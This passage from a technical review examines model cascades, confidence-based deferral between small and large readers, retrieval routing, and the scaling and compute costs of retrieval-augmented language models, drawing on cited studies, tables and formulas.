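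When the cascade sent a quarter of the questions to the large model, it took 28 to 58% less time than using the large model for every question. When it sent half, it took 1 to 32% less, because the small model still runs on every question and the ones sent to the large model can be unusually long.

### When the large model fails too

On MMLU-ProX-Lite, confidence was nearly useless for choosing which questions to send to the larger model. Its AUROC for finding correctable errors averaged 0.510, where chance is 0.5, and deferral by confidence beat random deferral only for Llama 3.2, by 1.1 points.

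The small models' confidence was a poor predictor of whether their answers were correct. In each model's most confident fifth of answers, Qwen3 1.7B was wrong 63% of the time, Gemma 3 1B 77% and Llama 3.2 1B 86%. Llama's most confident answers were slightly less accurate than its answers overall.

Better confidence estimates would have had limited benefit, because the smaller and larger models both failed on 64 to 67% of the questions. The larger models corrected only about a fifth of the smaller ones' errors, compared with 56 to 64% on Belebele. They also replaced one right answer with a wrong one for every two errors they corrected, compared with one for every four to six on Belebele.

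A perfect router still scored 7 to 9 points above the large model, so deferring the right questions would have helped. In retrieval-based question answering, the closest equivalent to the questions that both models get wrong is probably a question about an obscure fact that the search fails to find and neither model learned in training. Declining to answer such a question is better than deferring it.

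### Which languages get the large model's help

The cascade ranked questions from all four languages together by the small model's confidence, so it sent a larger share of a language's questions to the large model if the small model was less confident in that language. When half of all questions were sent, the average share was 44% for English, 51% for Hindi, 52% for Urdu and 53% for Bangla. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of test and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

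For Qwen3 on Belebele, the cascade sent 28% of English questions and 59% of Hindi questions to the larger model. This was mostly sensible, because the larger model improved accuracy by 27 points in Hindi but only 16 in English. For Llama 3.2, the cascade sent 42% of English questions and 68% of Bangla questions to the larger model, even though the larger model helped most in English, by 36 points, compared with 23 in Bangla. The small model's uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the larger model could improve accuracy.

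Sending the same share of questions to the larger model in every language made no clear difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. On average, it raised accuracy by 1.35 points in English and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages. The same problem could arise wherever one threshold covers different kinds of question, such as when an index mixes legal contracts with product manuals.

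### Similar accuracy, different confidence

A cascade for marking school mathematics shows how much small models can differ in discrimination. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Tyler Burleigh of Khan Academy used 2,100 judgements on whether a student had shown understanding of a concept in a conversation with a chatbot. Three experts had labelled each one. Small models from three companies gave a judgement and stated their confidence in it, and low-confidence cases went to a larger model from the same company. (The companies don't publish parameter counts, so "small" here means cheap.)

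The table measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement:

| Small and large model | Small model's accuracy | AUROC | Deferred | Kappa: small → cascade → large | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 → 0.802 → 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 88.2% | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 → 0.763 → 0.770 | 49% |
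| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 89.5% | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 → 0.783 → 0.810 | 81% |

The small models' accuracies are within 4 points of each other, but their AUROCs range from 0.678 to 0.857. Gemini Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, and 87% of its answers were at 99 or 100. A confidence threshold is of little use here, because raising it to the next value would defer a large block of answers at once.

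Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence score is the main limit on cascades, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Claude cascade ended closer to its large model than the Gemini cascade did, mainly because Haiku started closer. It closed about 50% of the gap between its two models, while the Gemini cascade closed about 60%. In one case, the choice of small model also mattered more than the cascade did. Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the GPT cascade at about half the cost, though the difference in scores is within the margin of error.

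Some apparent failures of confidence may come from disputed labels. Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 when all three experts agreed and 0.620 when they didn't. Debatable reference answers to factual questions would probably have the same effect.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B when used alone, but it made the best first stage of a cascade because it was better at checking its own answers. The paper also found that, ignoring response time, a single large model generally beat a cascade once a wrong answer cost more than $0.10.

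Mudgal tested cascades with first models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters, sending a question to a larger model when the first model's sampled answers disagreed too much. Average accuracy rose by 26 points when SmolLM2 360M deferred to Phi-3.5-mini, but only by 3 when it deferred to SmolLM2 1.7B. With Gemma 3, accuracy fell by 3 points because the 1B model repeated the same wrong answers, so its samples rarely disagreed enough for a question to be deferred.

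These figures are very noisy. Before any questions were deferred, the same Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 15%, 24% and 35% on one dataset in three runs. Mudgal also didn't compare the cascades with using the large model for everything, which might have used fewer tokens and been more accurate. The cascades typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for the small model alone.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

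*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades without retrieval on factual questions, including TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. It compared the best two-model cascade with the best single model at the same budget, choosing from eight models that ranged from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over budgets, the cascade gained 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and 6.2 to 8.2 on SimpleQA, depending on which confidence score was used.

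Simple scores did nearly as well as trained ones. On TriviaQA, using the lowest token probability in the answer as the score gave a gain of 6.5 points. Following the deferral rule, a model trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness gave a gain of 6.6 or 7.2 points, depending on its inputs. Using more than two models rarely helped, and never by more than 0.43 points on average.

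Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a score adds over random deferral, averaged over every possible share of deferred questions. Let a and A be the small and large models' accuracies. Let r be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and R the AUROC of that same confidence for the large model's answers. Then

average gain = a(1 − a)(r − ½) − A(1 − A)(R − ½).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large one 80%, and r is 0.75. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to whether the large model is right, R is 0.5 and the average gain is 6 points. If low confidence mostly means that the question is hard for both models, R might also be 0.75, and the gain drops to 2 points even though the small model's AUROC is the same.

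Retrieval probably raises R when both models read the same passages, because a failed search hurts both. The large model's memory lowers R. An operator therefore has to measure R on the retrieval system itself, by running both models on a sample of questions.

### Questions that only the small model gets right

A cascade can be more accurate than its large model only if the small model correctly answers some questions that the large one gets wrong. In Hossen and colleagues' tests, these made up 3 to 9% of questions. They were far more common in *Collaborative Enhancement of Large and Small Models for Question Answering*, an AAAI conference paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Its small model was RoBERTa, a 2019 design with under 0.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each dataset. Its large model was Llama 3 70B, which was not fine-tuned on the datasets.

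On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, both models answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, only Llama answered another 32.6% correctly, and only RoBERTa another 25.4%. Llama's accuracy was therefore 62.6% and RoBERTa's 55.4%, but always choosing the model that was right, when either was, would give 88.0%.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this. With four options, random guessing would correctly answer about a quarter of the questions Llama gets wrong, or roughly 9% of all questions, which is far below 25.4%. The rest probably comes from RoBERTa's training on ReClor, which may have taught it real skills or only patterns in how the dataset's writers phrase wrong options.

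The study used no retrieval, so its percentages don't apply to a reader that is given passages. Kim and Lee's results with fine-tuned T5 readers fit the study's more general point that a small model trained for the task makes different errors from a large general one. There is therefore more reason to combine a trained small reader with a large general model than to combine two sizes of the same model family.

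### Choosing a reader after the search

Of the experiments with retrieval, the widest comparison of reader sizes comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Query Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They ran 15 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with the same retrieved text, then trained a router of 136 million parameters to pick one. The router, RAGRouter, reads both the question and the text, so it works after the search and before any reader starts. These are some of the accuracies, under the rule that accepts any answer containing the reference:

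| Reader | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45.2% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 39.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.8% | 40.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% | 51.7% | 87.9% |
| RAGRouter's choice | 48.5% | 56.7% | 90.8% |
| Perfect choice among 15 | 54.4% | 69.2% | 96.3% |

On PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects, the smallest reader is as accurate as the largest. Even picking the best of all 15 models for each question would reach only 54.4% accuracy, so when one reader can't answer a question from the passages, the others usually can't either. Sending these questions to a larger model would almost never help.

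On TriviaQA, the 0.5B reader is 49 points behind Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant and false passages to the text for TriviaQA and Natural Questions to imitate a poor search. The large models are probably less affected by these passages because they have memorized many of the answers.

RAGRouter averaged 64.5% across all the tests, compared with 60.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Five routers that ignored the retrieved text averaged between 55.1% and 61.2%, and the best of them rarely improved on Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that routers built for closed-book questions are not worth using with retrieval unless they also take the passages as input. However, the sample is small. Judging from the percentages, Natural Questions and TriviaQA had about 240 test questions each, so RAGRouter's lead over the best model on TriviaQA is 7 questions.

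The router favored faster models when their scores were close. This let it match Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TriviaQA in about 1.2 seconds per question instead of 2.0. On medical questions with passages from Wikipedia, it saved only 0.24 seconds out of 2.

*SkewRoute*, by Wang and colleagues, uses only the spread of the retrieval scores, so it needs no trained router. Besides testing two models at a time, they added Qwen2.5 14B between the 7B and 72B models, which considerably improved the trade-off between accuracy and cost. The 14B model costs twice as much per token as the 7B one, while the 72B model costs almost six times as much as the 14B. If most of the benefit of size comes from the first step up, it may be better to send low-confidence questions to a moderately larger model than to the largest one.

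### Answering without the generator

The system in *EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) often skips the language model. Rules pick the most suitable sentence from the retrieved text, and the system returns it as the answer if its confidence score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, a 205-million-parameter model writes an answer, or the system refuses because the search found nothing close enough. In a test with 500 questions, the system answered 85% with a sentence extracted this way.

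That share is a poor indicator of quality. The system's F1 score was only 0.226, compared with 0.224 for extraction alone and 0.171 for the language model alone, so adding the language model to extraction raised the score by just 0.002.

The confidence requirement is also very easy to meet. A sentence gets up to 0.3 for length, with the full amount at 25 words, up to 0.4 for words shared with the question, and 0.09, 0.3 or 0.45 for how well it fits the type of question. A 25-word sentence with the middle type score therefore reaches 0.6 without sharing any words with the question. Nahal calls the formula a heuristic and says the most important next step is a learned score.

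The claimed speed is also doubtful. Nahal calculates an average of 0.93 seconds per question from 45 milliseconds for extraction and 5.9 seconds for generation, but the measured average was 6.00 seconds, and extraction alone took 6.29 seconds. Because the system has no large model, it shows only that a program can decide when to skip generation. It provides no evidence of how accurately a better reader would have answered the questions for which generation was skipped.

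### Evidence from running services

No published study appears to have measured a cascade from a small to a large reader in a live retrieval service. Burleigh used Khan Academy conversations from real assessments, but ran every model on them afterwards and simulated the cascade. Hossen and colleagues also worked from stored answers.

*CASCADIA* (Jiang and Fu, 2025) tests a system for running cascades of DeepSeek and Llama models under changing demand. The system handled 2.4 times as many requests on average as the comparison systems, with the same answer-quality target. The tests used workload traces, which show how a cascade handles traffic but not whether it answers users correctly. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking benchmark in which one configuration sent difficult situations to a larger model. The reported costs exclude developers'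 time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a live service often lacks.

The closest evidence comes from *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), which tested a cascade of search methods on real users' queries to a production retrieval system. The system ran an ordinary search first and used HyDE only if that search found no sources. HyDE is a slower method in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for text that resembles it. The first search found sources for 72.2% of queries, and the cascade cut response time by 31.8% compared with always using HyDE.

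On real queries, the cascade also gave better results than always using HyDE, but always using HyDE did better on artificial queries made of keywords or cluttered with extra text. A cascade tuned on benchmark questions may therefore have the wrong threshold for the questions people actually ask.

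## Scaling studies: dividing compute between model size and retrieval

A developer who trains a model can decide how much knowledge to store in its parameters and how much to leave in a searchable collection. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of this choice, in which a model called RETRO, given a database of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a retrieval model that used only 64 training examples to reach over 42% on Natural Questions, 3 points more than a model with 50 times as many parameters. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B, when it could search 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the closed-book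 13B model on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but not on two tests that need more reasoning.

### A scaling law with a retrieval term

Singh and colleagues measured how the benefit of retrieval changes with model size and training. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They searched collections of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source and put the five best passages in the prompt. Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. A perplexity of 1 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and higher values mean lower probabilities.

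A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's performance from its size and training. This one is

L = A·n^−α + B·d^−β + L₀ − C·n^−δ·s^−ζ·log(1 + ηr).

L is the perplexity, n the number of parameters, d the number of pretraining tokens and r the number of tokens in the collection, with n, d and r in billions. The last input, s, is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter, divided by 10.

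The first three terms describe a model without retrieval. The first shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the training text grows, and L₀ is the perplexity that would remain no matter how large both became. The last term is the gain from retrieval. C sets its size, and the logarithm makes it grow more and more slowly as the collection grows. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive.

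On Natural Questions, the fit gives C = 0.013, δ = 0.60 and ζ = 0.26. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 pretraining tokens per parameter and a 1-billion-token collection, n, s and r are all 1, and retrieval lowers perplexity by 0.18. A 3-billion-parameter model with the same ratio and collection gains 3^−0.60 times as much, or about 0.09. Training the smaller model on ten times as much text would reduce its gain to about 0.10.

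Both δ and ζ are positive on seven of the nine tests. Letting the gain depend on size and training improved the predictions on all nine, but only slightly. The average error on configurations left out of the fit was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a law that gives every model the same gain and 9.2% for one with no retrieval term.

### How much text the collection needs

A collection with one token per parameter gave a median 91% of the largest gain. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that is 1 billion tokens, or about a third of the usual Wikipedia collection. Under the fitted law, doubling a collection of that size raises the gain by only 5%. The law can't show how small a useful collection could be, because on every test η reached the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

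This result is a poor guide to how large a collection should be for factual questions. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, doubling a collection of 22 million web pages raised exact match by 2 to 6 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although those pages probably already held more than one token per parameter for most of the reader models. The results may differ because of what was measured. Singh and colleagues found that many of their retrieved passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Such passages can make the correct wording more probable, and even a small collection will usually have one, but a passage with the exact fact is harder to find. In their experiments, the exact-match error on Natural Questions hardly changed.

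Singh and colleagues also compared searching new text with searching text the model had been trained on. For models of 728 million parameters or more, searching the training text gave 72 to 92% of the gain from searching new text. The advantage of new text was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero with more training. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model text that it had only partly stored during training.

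### A more probable answer can still be wrong

Accuracy gave the opposite result to perplexity. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to error rates on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on all six, so larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. On ARC-Challenge, for example, ten times as much training per parameter multiplies the perplexity gain by 0.69 and the accuracy gain by 6.6.

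Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, uses an invented example to show how the two measures can disagree. The example is a question with two possible answers, A and B, of which A is correct. The confidence column is calculated from his probabilities.

| Model | Retrieval | Probability of A | Perplexity of A | Model's answer | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
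| Small | No | 0.35 | 2.86 | B (wrong) | 0.65 |
| Small | Yes | 0.45 | 2.22 | B (wrong) | 0.55 |
| Large | No | 0.49 | 2.04 | B (wrong) | 0.51 |
| Large | Yes | 0.55 | 1.82 | A (right) | 0.55 |

Retrieval raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.10 in the small model and 0.06 in the large one. The probability rises above one half only in the large model, so only that model's answer changes.

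With retrieval, both models have an answer confidence of 0.55, but one is wrong and the other is right. An operator sees only the model's confidence in its chosen answer, not the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A study can therefore show that retrieval makes correct answers more probable in small models without showing that those models are more reliable at a given confidence.

The small model's gain may still be useful for deferral. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the wrong answer the model gives without retrieval (confidence 0.65) but defer the question when the model uses retrieval (confidence 0.55).

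Emadi's example doesn't fully explain the measurements, and Emadi doesn't claim that it does. Singh and colleagues also measured a Brier loss over all the answer options, which changes smoothly, with no threshold. In Emadi's example, this loss improves more for the small model (from 0.845 to 0.605) than for the large one (from 0.520 to 0.405), but in the experiments it improved more for larger models on five of the six tests.

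A passage on the right topic may simply make every option more probable. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.03, and a passage doubles both. The correct option still has only 40% of their combined probability, so the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model may be better at using the passage to tell the options apart.

The advantage of larger models probably doesn't continue indefinitely. In the fusion-physics test from *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, retrieval helped the small Gemma 4 model far more than it helped GPT-5.4, mostly by reducing serious physics errors. All of Singh and colleagues' models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest may have been too weak to use retrieved passages.

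### Searching the training data again

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five larger models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and then let each search the datasets used for training, about 1.2 trillion tokens in all. A 0.6-billion-parameter model embedded the documents (turned them into vectors), and another of the same size reranked the top 100 results for each question.

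They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. To express the benefit of retrieval as an amount of computation, they fitted a curve to the scores of models without retrieval and used it to estimate how much pretraining those models would need to match each score achieved with retrieval.

| Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Gain | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
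|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 points | 5.3 times |
| 12.6B | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 points | 7.2 times |
| 23.3B | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 points | 4.7 times |
| 36.8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 points | 4.2 times |
| 77.8B | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 points | 2.9 times |

On average, adding retrieval helped as much as using 4.9 times the pretraining compute. The figure for the largest model is the least certain, because it comes from extending the curve to almost three times the compute of any model Fang and colleagues trained.

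Every model with retrieval scored higher than the next larger model without it. The 6.4B model, the only small one in the table, narrowly beat the closed-book 12.6B model but was 5.6 points behind the 23.3B one.

The gain in accuracy shrinks with model size here, but it grew with size among Singh and colleagues' models. Both patterns could be right if the gain peaks around a few billion parameters, where a model reads well enough to use a passage but still lacks many facts. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tests and search systems.

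Little of the gain seems to have come from retrieving the test questions themselves. The datasets contained 14.1% of MMLU, but removing documents that overlapped with the questions made little difference to the MMLU results.

The benefit also depends heavily on the type of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval with reranking raised MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%, while taking a vote among several sampled answers reached 75.3% without retrieval. On SimpleQA, whose answers are obscure facts, retrieval raised accuracy from 1.5% to 74.0%. The quality of the text also mattered. With Wikipedia as the only source, Fang and colleagues raised SimpleQA accuracy from 59.1% to 69.0% by replacing a public copy with their own, which kept more tables and information boxes.

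A developer can also put the extra knowledge in a second model. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter "memory" model on the results of nearest-neighbour searches. With it, a 410-million-parameter model outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two smaller models together have about 7.3 billion parameters, 39% fewer than the larger one, so running them takes roughly as much computer memory as running a 7-billion-parameter model.

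### Building, updating and running costs

A saving in pretraining doesn't establish that a retrieval system is cheaper overall. Emadi adds up the costs over a system's lifetime. If the average cost per query stays constant, his formula becomes

total cost = building + updating + number of queries × cost per query.

He compares two invented systems of equal quality. The larger model costs 5,000 units to build and 0.04 per query. The retrieval system costs 1,600 units to build, including its index, and 0.09 per query. Ignoring updates, their total costs are equal at

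(5,000 − 1,600) / (0.09 − 0.04) = 68,000 queries.

The retrieval system uses less compute below that volume and more above it. If updating the index took another 1,000 units, the crossing point would fall to 48,000. If the larger model needed retraining to keep its facts current, the crossing point would rise.

Many operators download an open model and pay nothing for its training. If that reduced the larger model's building cost below 1,600 units, the larger model would be cheaper at every volume in this example. The result reverses if the retrieval system has the lower cost per query. This is possible, since an 8B model with passages answered faster than a closed-book 32B model in Dong and colleagues' timings.

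A fair comparison has to include at least five costs that a count of parameters or training tokens misses:

| Cost | When the operator pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Once, then at each update | For Singh and colleagues' 1B model, embedding the collection took 53% as much computation as pretraining |
| Passage scorer | Every search | Kim and Lee's estimator runs 100 times per question |
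| Longer prompts | Every answer with passages | 4,900 to 6,500 tokens per question for the standard methods in *BM25 Wins at Scale* |
| Probe, a closed-book answer used to decide whether to search | Every question | 107 milliseconds for Dong and colleagues' 8B model on TriviaQA |
| Wasted small-model calls | Every question that a cascade defers | 7 to 47% of cases in the Khan Academy experiment |

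Building the retrieval index can take as much compute as retrieval saves in pretraining. On Natural Questions, at about 10 pretraining tokens per parameter, Singh and colleagues estimated that one token in the retrieval collection replaced 2.7 tokens of pretraining. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations per token, so each token in the collection saves roughly 16 billion operations. But embedding that token with their 8-billion-parameter embedding model also takes about 16 billion operations.

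Building the index takes much less compute with a smaller embedding model. By the same method, Fang and colleagues' index would have taken about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is 25% of the pretraining compute for their smallest model and 0.2% for their largest. Including the index would reduce the smallest model's multiplier from 5.3 to about 4.2 and barely change the largest model's.

Retrieval makes prompts longer, which adds computation to every query. Singh and colleagues estimate that it adds about 12 trillion operations per query for the 1B model, mostly because five long passages can fill the model's 4,096-token input. A closed-book model with nearly 50 billion parameters could read a 128-token question with the same number of operations. After about 49 million queries, the added computation would equal the amount used to pretrain the 1B model.

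The search method can change these figures greatly. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, an agent that explored the files itself used 226,000 to 343,000 tokens per question. Across 500 questions, it scored 77.4, compared with 74.7 for BM25, but used 39 times as many tokens.

### Checking one published claim

*Less LLM, More Documents* claims that a 1.7B model with a collection four times as large outperforms a 4B model. The smaller model scores higher on Natural Questions (29.9% to 28.5% exact match), the same on WebQuestions (20.3%), and slightly lower on TriviaQA (59.0% to 59.8%).

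The paper estimates that the 1.7B reader uses about 6 trillion operations per question. Scaling that figure by parameter count gives about 14 trillion for the 4B reader, so the smaller reader uses about 8 trillion fewer. These figures include the long prompts. Both systems rerank the same number of documents, so the passage scorer doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes that difference a smaller share of the total compute. Neither system uses a probe or defers questions.

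The main omission from this comparison is the larger index. The smaller reader needs three additional parts of the collection, or about 66 million web pages. Embedding them would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming 1,000 tokens per page and an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. The smaller reader saves 8 trillion operations per question, so it would have to answer about 10 million questions to offset the compute used for embedding. The additional vectors would also take up about 270 gigabytes before compression, and the operator would have to keep four times as many pages up to date.

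The 4B reader with the smaller collection would therefore need less computation for a service that answers a million questions in its lifetime. An operator who already has the larger index would save computation by using it, starting with the first question.
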